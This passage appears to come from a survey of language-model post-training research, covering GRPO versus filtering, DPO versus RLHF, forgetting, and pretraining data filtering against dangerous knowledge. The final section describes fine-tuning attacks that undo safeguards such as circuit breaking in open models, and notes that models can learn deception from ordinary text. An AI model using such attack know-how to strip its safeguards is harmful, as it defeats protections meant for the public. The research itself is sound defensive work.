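Partial credit helps because developers can sample from the model again after each improvement. Suppose a solution needs six correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. The model then has a one-in-a-million chance of completing the solution.

If the reward counts how many steps a sample gets right before its first mistake, about 10% of samples earn some reward in the first round. Suppose training on them makes the first step reliable. In the second round, 10% of samples then get the second step right as well, and so on. With 61 samples per round, or 366 in total, there is a 99% chance that every one of the six rounds produces a sample that gets the next step right. Best-of-N would need 4.6 million samples from the base model for the same chance of getting all six steps right.

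It is generous to assume that training makes each step perfectly reliable, but the advantage doesn't depend on that. If training raised the success rate of each step only to 50%, a sample in the last round would get all six steps right with probability 0.5⁵ × 0.1, or one in 320. About 1,500 samples would give a 99% chance of at least one success.

When only a complete solution earns a reward, there is a 0.04% chance that any of the first 366 samples earns one. If none does, the model doesn't change, and the second round has the same chance of success as the first. Resampling therefore helps only if the current model can already earn some reward.

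The final model's KL divergence from the base model is log(1,000,000), or 13.8, whichever way we find the solution. Reweighting the base model's samples has to cover that distance at once, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the distance. Six rounds cover 2.3 each, so the numbers of samples they need add up instead of multiplying.

Repeated filtering has the same advantage. Developers can keep the samples that got furthest, fine-tune on them and draw fresh samples from the new model. This procedure gets through the same six steps, just as repeated curation can follow the same path as RLHF with a shrinking penalty. A single filter applied to a fixed dataset does fall behind.

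The type of reward also matters, because a checker that only compares the final answer with a key can't give partial credit. A learned reward can score an unfinished solution, though it may reward steps that don't lead to a correct one. Foster and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions about the model, exploring step by step makes the required computation depend on the coverage of individual tokens instead of whole outputs.

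### Learning from failed samples

Repeated filtering still ignores the information in failed samples. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) measured the effect of this with a network trained from scratch on a small artificial grammar of rewriting rules, under which "dff" might contract to "b". The network then had to reduce long strings to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the network had to invent valid shortcuts that combined several contractions.

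One experiment compared GRPO with repeated filtering on the same prompts. Both methods drew fresh samples from the current model and scored them only by their final answers. Filtering improved faster at first but leveled off, while GRPO kept improving and overtook it, with the largest gap on the hardest problems. The pretrained network had solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

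Filtering fell behind because it copies everything in a successful sample, including steps that break the rules but happen not to spoil the answer. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same prompt. Leaving aside details such as the KL penalty, it makes a type of step more likely in proportion to

(share of successes that contain it) − (share of failures that contain it)

Suppose two of eight samples succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. The filter keeps both successes, so it trains the model to use the shortcut. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in a smaller share of the successes (50%) than of the failures (83%). In practice, filtering produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO did.

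A program can verify each step in this grammar, so a filter that checked every step could have removed those samples. Few programs can do that for ordinary text, so GRPO's advantage may be larger there. But GRPO also needs at least one success in the group, and it depends on the pretraining data. When that data rarely chained several contractions together, the network never reliably found the shortcuts, even if single contractions were just as common.

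Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, which they first taught to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. They then trained it with GRPO and tested it on four difficulty levels too hard for the gate-by-gate method. It solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 test circuits, the GRPO-trained model also correctly used a simplification that training had never demonstrated or required.

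### Losing the best outputs while the reward rises

Reinforcement learning depends on the coverage of the current model, which can get worse during training. Suppose a prompt has one best output with reward 1 and probability 1/6, a decent output with reward 0.9 and probability 1/2, and a huge number of worthless outputs that share the remaining third. The average reward is about 0.62. If the model has one adjustable score per output, REINFORCE changes each score in proportion to

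probability of the output · (its reward − the average reward)

This is about 0.06 for the best output and 0.14 for the decent one, which gains faster because the model produces it three times as often. Probabilities must add up to one, so its growth takes probability from the other outputs, including the best. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the average reward has risen to 0.77, but the probability of the best output has fallen from 17% to 12%. A filter that kept only the best output would need about six base-model samples for each one it kept.

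In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this coverage collapse and prove that it can become extreme. In their example, the base model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. Before REINFORCE gets within ε of the maximum reward, it drives that response's probability down to a value exponentially small in 1/√ε, even though the average reward rises throughout. The gradient then almost vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the collapse.

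A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. For the model to end up within ε of the maximum reward, the penalty's strength β can be at most on the order of ε. A penalty this weak starts to pull the model back only after the best response has become exponentially rare.

Huang and colleagues show that developers can avoid the problem by periodically resetting the reference to the latest model, so that the penalty measures distance from that model instead of the original one. The penalty can then be strong, because the model has to move only a short way between resets.

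If each phase reaches its optimum exactly, the model after t phases is the reward tilt with β/t in place of β. The best responses never become less likely from one phase to the next. The average reward after t phases is within β · log(C)/t of the maximum, where C is the average number of base-model samples needed to find a best response. With C = 6 and β = 1, 36 phases are enough to get within 0.05 of the maximum. Real training only approximates each optimum, but if the approximation is close enough, the model after every phase still gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did, for most prompts.

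Best-of-N and fine-tuning on filtered samples from the base model already have guarantees that depend only on the base model's coverage, because training never changes the model they sample from. Selecting data is safer than plain REINFORCE in this respect. But the collapse is a worst case in a simplified model, and the proofs for practical algorithms with resets assume that training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. These results don't show how often large language models lose their best outputs in this way.

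### Does long training create new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities it lacked, meaning here ones it wouldn't have shown in any feasible number of attempts. Both sides rely mainly on exact checkers and pass@k.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it doesn't. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256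 attempts, fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25. They also found that a weak KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. This fits the theory that a fixed reference doesn't protect coverage, although the theory doesn't predict that a penalty would reduce coverage.

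Liu and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite with ProRL, which trains for much longer and includes reference resets. They report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved problems that its base model could not, even with extensive sampling. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes lasting gains from ProRL on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others.

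In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. The rates are closer than these totals because the base model had solved about three quarters of the questions. ProRL failed on 6.8% of those and solved 5.7% of the rest. Some questions near the limit would also change from solved to unsolved, or the reverse, by chance.

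Whether ProRL kept its lead over its base model as attempts increased depended on the task. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including a larger graph-coloring problem, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to training that narrows the model to one approach on problems the base model solves only occasionally, so that it loses other approaches that would sometimes have worked.

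Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow coverage this way. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with both methods. Pass@256 stayed level or rose on all six math benchmarks after fine-tuning, but fell on four after reinforcement learning. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher than fine-tuning with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%).

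The choice of task explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mostly mathematics and programming, where base models have seen many complete solutions and can find most answers if they try often enough. In the experiments of Abdulsalam and colleagues, the models had learned the single steps but almost never combined them, and reinforcement learning produced behavior that had been practically out of reach. These results suggest that reinforcement learning can create new abilities from parts that the base model already has, but that current methods often just make existing solutions more reliable.

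The newest evidence also suggests that accuracy can rise without reducing coverage. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, but the advantage disappeared at 256 attempts per problem, where the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%.

They then let the base model write the solutions, substituting the trained model's next token only where the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of tokens. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. Sampling from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power, which amplifies its existing preferences, brought no consistent gain on these problems.

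With 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model alone, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Choosing at random between whole responses from the two models solved 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining them within a response. Zhang and colleagues use the method for diagnosis because it runs both models for every token.

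## Which works better when the two are compared directly?

Training a reward model on annotators' comparisons and optimizing the language model against it usually works better than fitting the language model to the comparisons directly. This is surprising because the reward model can't contain more information about annotators' preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling new text from the language model adds none. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) reproduced this gap in controlled experiments and looked for the reason.

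### A theorem that predicts a tie

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the most common way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the reward tilt, q(y) = base(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(q(y) / base(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z cancels. The chance that annotators prefer A to B becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where

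d = β log(π(A) / base(A)) − β log(π(B) / base(B))

DPO uses the language model π as its own reward model. It adjusts π until the probabilities π implies for which response annotators prefer fit their actual choices as well as possible.

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF leads to the same model when the two classes match, which means that every available reward can be written as β log(π/base) for some available language model π, and the reverse. Fitting a reward and fitting a language model are then the same problem in different notation. If DPO's solution is π*, the best-fitting reward is β log(π*/base). Reinforcement learning looks for the tilt of the base model by this reward:

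base(y) · exp(log(π*(y) / base(y))) = π*(y)

A theorem shows that optimizing against a learned reward produces the same model as DPO. It holds for any number of comparisons, whatever outputs they cover, but it assumes that both methods reach their exact optimum and that the model class contains the best solution.

### Same comparisons, different results

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on Pythia, a family of small open models, which they trained to summarize Reddit posts. In the offline arm, they ran DPO on human comparisons of summaries. In the online arm, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint, and used it to score 25 summaries per post sampled from the language model. They then ran DPO on the best and worst summaries for each post. Both arms used the same hyperparameters and number of training steps, though the online arm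 needed extra computation for the reward model and the samples.

OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the online arm's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO. It required no new human judgments and improved the model more than a second pass over the human comparisons did.

The online arm generated new examples, selected some with a learned reward and trained on the selection, rather than using a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm. The result is therefore evidence for using a learned reward to judge the model's own samples, but not evidence that reinforcement learning works better than data selection.

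Several explanations for the gap fit the results poorly. The gap did not shrink here even though both arms used the same penalty, so DPO probably didn't lose because it controls the distance from the base model badly. Nearly tripling the online training set by adding prompts barely changed the win rate, so the additional samples probably didn't help just by making the optimization easier. Swamy and colleagues also removed the variety in the data by drawing every summary from one model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. An online round still improved the DPO model, so it seems unlikely that the gap arises because reward models benefit more than language models from varied data.

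Reward models may also generalize better to unfamiliar outputs, which could explain why they chose better summaries from new samples than DPO models did. But that can't explain why they also predicted held-out choices from the original data more accurately.

### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a model that judges text well can be simpler than one that writes it well. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that produces paths has to choose the right direction at every cell. Similarly, a language model has to choose each token in view of everything that might follow it, but a reward model scores the finished text.

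If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good language model. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the language models that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all language models. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because reward models and language models can correspond one to one even when a simple reward model corresponds to a complicated language model.

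Three results support the explanation. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked the best of N summaries almost as well as reward models as large as the language model. When the summaries had to be two words long, which makes writing about as simple as judging, online training gained only about 1 point. Online training gained nothing when the researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference summary, because judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and a model that knows the reference could write it.

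The result of the two-word test could also have another explanation. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset can cover most of them. New samples from online training would then add little, even if judging a summary were no easier than writing one.

A large, lasting advantage for online training on tasks where judging is as hard as generating would count against the hypothesis. So would a gap that remained with unlimited comparisons, because enough data should eventually fully determine the language model. Swamy and colleagues found a roughly constant gap as they varied the amount of data, but this is weak evidence because even their full dataset may be far too small. They also predict a larger gap on tasks that need long plans but did not test this.

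A model doesn't necessarily judge answers better than it writes them. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow detailed instructions, using another language model as the judge. When the judge was a copy of Command R7B from before the training, the trained model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, stayed at about 74%. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the score rose to 82% in the same number of steps.

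### Filtering and reinforcement learning with the same checker

The most closely matched comparison of the two methods used an exact checker to judge examples the model wrote itself. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base counting problems with single integer answers, such as finding the sum of the numbers in a range that remain after several filters. For filtered fine-tuning, Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions per problem from the base model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for several passes. GRPO trained on fresh samples from the current model.

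The comparison used 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. Both methods used 19,200 sampled solutions on the easy and mixed sets. The base model's accuracy on 300 new problems was 67.3%.

| Training | Easy problems | Mixed problems | Curated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
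| Filtered fine-tuning, three rounds | not tested | not tested | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |

GRPO led by 8 to 11 points even though Chaudhry tried only one setting for it and nine for each single-round filter, so tuning doesn't explain the lead. Two control runs, one rewarding answers at random and the other rewarding only their format, ended below the base model. The base model could already solve 98% of a 100-problem sample within 64 attempts, so an inability to produce correct answers wasn't the obstacle.

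Chaudhry had predicted that the curated problems would give the filter most of GRPO's advantage. GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results, so it in effect selects problems of intermediate difficulty. But selecting such problems in advance didn't help the filter.

A different problem may have been that the filter's data contained too few solutions to hard problems. The filter kept every correct solution, so it collected many more examples from problems the model often solved than from problems it rarely solved. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 examples. GRPO made most of its gains on hard problems. Limiting the number of solutions per problem might therefore narrow the gap with GRPO without reinforcement learning, but Chaudhry didn't test this.

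Resampling twice, for three rounds of filtering in total, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points on the curated set. That figure is uncertain because re-evaluating the same model on another machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, and the three-round version also trained on more examples. Chaudhry cites earlier studies in which filtered training came close to GRPO. Those studies resampled at every iteration, and one had about 860,000 problems available.

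### Imitating a better source

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples from a source better than the model itself, which can help far more than a reward. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to diagnose faulty set-ups for training AI models. Their task generator supplied 1,200 perfect answers, and a program graded each part of the model's answers.

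On the hard test tasks, the model's average score rose from 0.309 out of 1 to 0.828 after fine-tuning on the perfect answers, and then to 0.830 after sixty steps of GRPO. The same amount of GRPO without the fine-tuning raised the score only to 0.325. Sagtani and Garg expected reinforcement learning to help most in two categories. In those categories, it added 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard tasks, which could be chance, and 0.33 points on tasks with unfamiliar wording and fault variants.

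After fine-tuning, GRPO had little left to learn from, because it needs differences in score between answers to the same task. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the model didn't solve perfectly every time, its three sampled answers all got the same score because the model made the same mistake each time.

The two stages were given different information. A perfect answer contains exactly what the model should write, whereas a score only measures how good the model's own attempt was. The GRPO run was also short, with 7,680 samples and one random seed. The experiment strongly supports obtaining good answers when they are available, but it doesn't show which method makes better use of the same judgments.

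In one of Dash and colleagues' experiments, training against a learned reward worked better than imitating a stronger model. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 turn each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. GPT-OSS-20B answered these questions about each response, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model on responses written by GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times as large as the judge.

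| Command R7B | Instructions (IFEval) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% | 87.6% | 35.7% |
| Imitation of the 120B model | 81.9% | 83.6% | 31.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 20B judge | 84.2% | 89.6% | 39.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, exact checker | 88.9% | 87.8% | 36.8% |

The learned reward leads by only 2.3 points on instruction following, and Dash and colleagues don't report giving both arms the same amount of compute. The reinforcement learning arm also had the advantage of checklists from DeepSeek-R1. Using the same checklists and judge to filter the larger model's responses would have been a fairer test of data selection. The difference in mathematics is more striking because neither arm trained on any mathematics.

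Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, found that training a model to imitate a much larger one can make it worse even at the subject it was trained on. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on a 235-billion-parameter model's solutions to 10,000 math problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 fell from 56.4% to 52.2%, while training it instead with GRPO and an exact answer checker raised its score to 59.4%.

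Reweighting the same solutions removed the damage. Wen and colleagues sampled two answers to each problem from the current model and multiplied the loss on the expert's solution by the fraction of those answers that were wrong, so a problem had no effect on training if both were right. This brought the score to 57.4%, with a quarter as many samples per problem as GRPO used. On the 2024 AMC, a high-school competition, the reweighted version scored 17.8% and GRPO 13.1%. But for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, GRPO was far ahead on MATH-500, at 36.2% against 24.2%. Both fine-tuning methods used ten times GRPO's learning rate, so these differences don't come from the training signal alone.

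### What failed attempts add

Filtering discards failures, which can carry useful information, as in the earlier lever game. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* measures how much failures help when the dataset is fixed. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each grade-school math problem in GSM8K, and an exact check of the answer labeled each solution right or wrong. Training on only the right solutions was stable but ended at a clearly lower accuracy than training on both right and wrong ones.

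The simplest way to use wrong solutions is to lower their probability, but on a fixed dataset this can ruin the model. For each wrong solution y, the loss contains log π(y), which has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss indefinitely by pushing the probability of a single wrong solution toward zero. In the experiment, most of the model's outputs eventually became unusable.

The paper fixes this by multiplying the penalty on a wrong solution by π(y)/source(y), capped at 1, so the penalty fades once the model has stopped producing that solution. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples already limits the penalty in this way, because the model rarely samples solutions it has learned to avoid.

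Accuracy was highest when correct solutions made up 10 to 20% of the total weight, and it dropped markedly above 50%. For example, if half the samples are correct, weighting each correct one at 0.3 and each wrong one at 1.7 puts 15% of the weight on correct solutions. For repeated training on GSM8K, the researchers kept only the first correct solution to each problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. This reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It worked less well in early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where correct solutions were scarce.

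Importance weights can't penalize an output, because a target distribution can't give it a negative probability. Penalizing failures therefore adds a training signal that filtering and reweighting leave out, and it doesn't require a stream of new samples or even any right answers. Jiang and colleagues describe a method that only penalizes wrong answers, which shifts probability to plausible alternatives. It often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning.

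Failures matter less when every update uses fresh samples. Suppose the model succeeds a quarter of the time. GRPO, leaving aside its rescaling, gives each success a weight of 0.75 and each failure −0.25, whereas a filter gives them 1 and 0. The two differ by 0.25 for every sample. Raising the weight of all fresh samples equally has no effect on average, because

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇ π(y) = 0

as the probabilities always sum to 1. So on average, a single update moves the model in the same direction with or without the failures. This no longer holds once training makes several passes over old samples, as Chaudhry's filter did.

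The equality on average may also help explain why filters that constantly resample can perform nearly as well as GRPO. It doesn't guarantee equal results, because real updates use only a handful of samples. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar experiment, a filter that drew fresh samples still fell behind.

### Why imitation causes more forgetting

The drop in Command R7B's mathematics scores is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning something new. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets under fine-tuning and under GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. Fine-tuning used answers from an outside source, and GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings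 and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks.

Scores on unrelated tasks stayed nearly constant as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but every gain from fine-tuning came with substantial forgetting, including small gains in mathematics.

The KL divergence between the trained and base models predicted the forgetting, even though the researchers measured the divergence only on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across language models trained by both methods, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

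The image experiment also shows why outside examples move a model further than necessary. A network was given a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, every even digit was correct. Suppose the base model answers 4 with probability 60%, 8 with 20%, 9 with 19% and 0 with 1%. Filtering out the wrong answer, 9, leaves about 74% for 4, 25% for 8 and 1% for 0, at a KL divergence from the base model of 0.21. A teacher that always answers 0 is also correct every time, but copying it gives a divergence of 4.6.

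Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution near the base model because it starts from answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove for a simplified setting that, with a reward of 0 or 1, it ends at the always-correct model closest to the base model. Fine-tuning on the base model's own samples, filtered for correctness, has the same target. When the researchers calculated the labels this closest model would give the digits and fine-tuned the network on them, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

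A further test separated the effect of the samples' source from the effect of learning from failures. On the chemistry questions, GRPO and a version of it that learned only from successes both trained on the current model's samples, and they caused similarly little forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning and SimPO, a relative of DPO that also learns from wrong answers, used outside samples and caused more forgetting. So although learning from failures can help a model learn a task, it doesn't seem to protect the model's other abilities.

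Dash and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference, which is that reinforcement learning changes fewer parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this pattern came from low-precision arithmetic, which rounds very small changes to zero. When they used higher precision, the pattern disappeared and the model performed just as well. They cannot yet explain why a shift on one task damages performance on others, and their language models had only 3 billion parameters.

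### When each method has the advantage

Imitation works better when good answers are easy to obtain and the model seldom produces them itself. Sagtani and Garg's perfect answers met both conditions. In the other two comparisons, the student imitated larger models on tasks it could already do to some extent, and imitation brought smaller gains or even losses. Developers who train a model to imitate an outside source should also test its unrelated abilities, because the score on the new task won't show what the model has forgotten.

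Reinforcement learning works better when the model succeeds some of the time, when judging an answer is easier than writing one, and when developers can generate many fresh samples. Training on filtered samples from the model itself needs the same conditions and, in theory, causes little forgetting. It should come closest to matching reinforcement learning if developers resample often and keep easy prompts from dominating the data.

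Chaudhry provides the cleanest comparison of a filter with reinforcement learning, but GRPO's lead there still reflects the combined effects of failed samples, fresher samples and a different balance of problems. Dash and colleagues and Wen and colleagues provide more confounded comparisons, because they changed the author of the examples along with the method. Only Swamy and colleagues and Dash and colleagues used a learned reward, and neither group tested it against a filter that applied the same reward to the same samples.

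## What does removing unwanted text from training data achieve?

Developers sometimes want to make it practically impossible for a model to produce certain outputs, such as instructions for making a virus more contagious. They can train a finished model to refuse, or delete the text that teaches the subject before pretraining starts. Deletion works well against specialized facts but less well against tendencies such as rudeness or deception. Some experiments suggest that a model is easier to correct if it has seen bad examples.

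### Knowledge and tendencies

Suppose the exact temperatures and quantities in a laboratory procedure appear in 300 papers and nowhere else. If a filter removes all 300, the remaining text doesn't determine those numbers. A model trained on it is no more likely to produce the right numbers than many wrong ones, and reinforcement learning could find them only by chance.

Removing examples of deception from training data may make a model deceive less often, but the model can still learn how to deceive from the remaining text. Deception requires knowing what is true, what the listener believes and how to phrase a false statement, and a model can learn all of this from novels, news and history books.

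*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the difference between knowledge and tendencies may explain why filtering has worked in some experiments and failed in others. In its account, knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency needs no precise knowledge.

Removing text about hacking seems to have an intermediate effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This is probably because exploiting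 a flaw takes mostly general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

### How a pretraining filter works

A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little compute per document. O'Brien and colleagues began with a blocklist of key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. They searched the whole corpus for those terms, and about 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to need further review.

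The remaining documents can go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled examples. It estimates the probability that each document is unwanted, and the filter removes documents whose probability exceeds a threshold. Running the classifier took about 0.8% of the computation used to train the main language model.

Even an accurate filter removes mostly good text when unwanted text is rare. Suppose 1% of a million documents are unwanted, and the filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 9,500 unwanted documents and 49,500 good ones, so only 16% of the removed documents are unwanted. It also misses 500 unwanted documents, which make up 0.05% of the filtered corpus. At the same rates, 50,000 unwanted documents would remain in a corpus of 100 million.

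Lowering the threshold catches more unwanted text but also discards more and more good text. If the filter now catches 99% of the unwanted documents but flags 15% of the rest, 100 unwanted documents remain. Removing the extra 400 unwanted documents also removes another 99,000 good ones.

Using two stages reduces false alarms, because a document is removed only if both stages flag it, but it also means that an unwanted document stays in the data if either stage misses it. The original rates could come from a blocklist that flags 97% of the unwanted documents and 10% of the others, followed by a classifier that removes 98% of the unwanted documents it receives and half of the others.

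When a filter wrongly removes 5% of the good documents in a large corpus, the losses aren't random. A filter for dangerous virology will mostly make mistakes on ordinary virology and medicine, so the model may lose much more than 5% of what it could have learned about those subjects. Losing 5% of the good documents at random would do little harm.

### A model that never learned the subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They preferred removing too much to removing too little. Their strong filter dropped every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final phase with more specialized text. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there.

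The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score well above chance without knowing much biology, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. The models trained on filtered data scored at chance on the harder version but showed no apparent overall loss on general tests, including the 53 subjects of the MMLU benchmark that have little to do with biology.

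Circuit breaking did about as well at this stage. This method trains a model, after pretraining, to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. The filtered models did slightly better on the harder version of the test, and the circuit-broken models did slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

Filtering withstood further training better than circuit breaking did, which matters because anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this attack better than any of the alternatives, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, which only suppresses what a model knows.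 It didn't raise the filtered models' scores, because the articles couldn't supply the knowledge those models had never learned.

An attacker with good data could continue the attack for longer. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. It is unknown how much good data an attacker would need.

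O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that text that resembled biology helped the models guess.

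Not every developer of open models filters for specific dangers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model whose pretraining filter removed duplicates, adult content and personal data. Reflection AI plans to add filters for individual harms. For now, it uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge, to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

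### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter can remove a sentence about a disease from an article about farming only by removing the whole article. Keeping or removing the article can affect what a model learns, because models learn from short passages. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They trained a small classifier to identify medical tokens so that they could process the whole corpus with little compute. To label the classifier's training data, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.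 They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and the label could spread to neighboring tokens.

The experiments tested two ways of using the classifier. The first leaves medical tokens in the model's input but never trains the model to predict them. The second also replaces those tokens with a marker, so they never appear in the input.

In models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, while the largest trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. If parameters and data grow in equal proportion, as is standard for efficient training, those unfiltered models would have about 20 million and 330 million parameters, respectively.

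The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They often answered open questions with nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. When the researchers varied the filtering threshold, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

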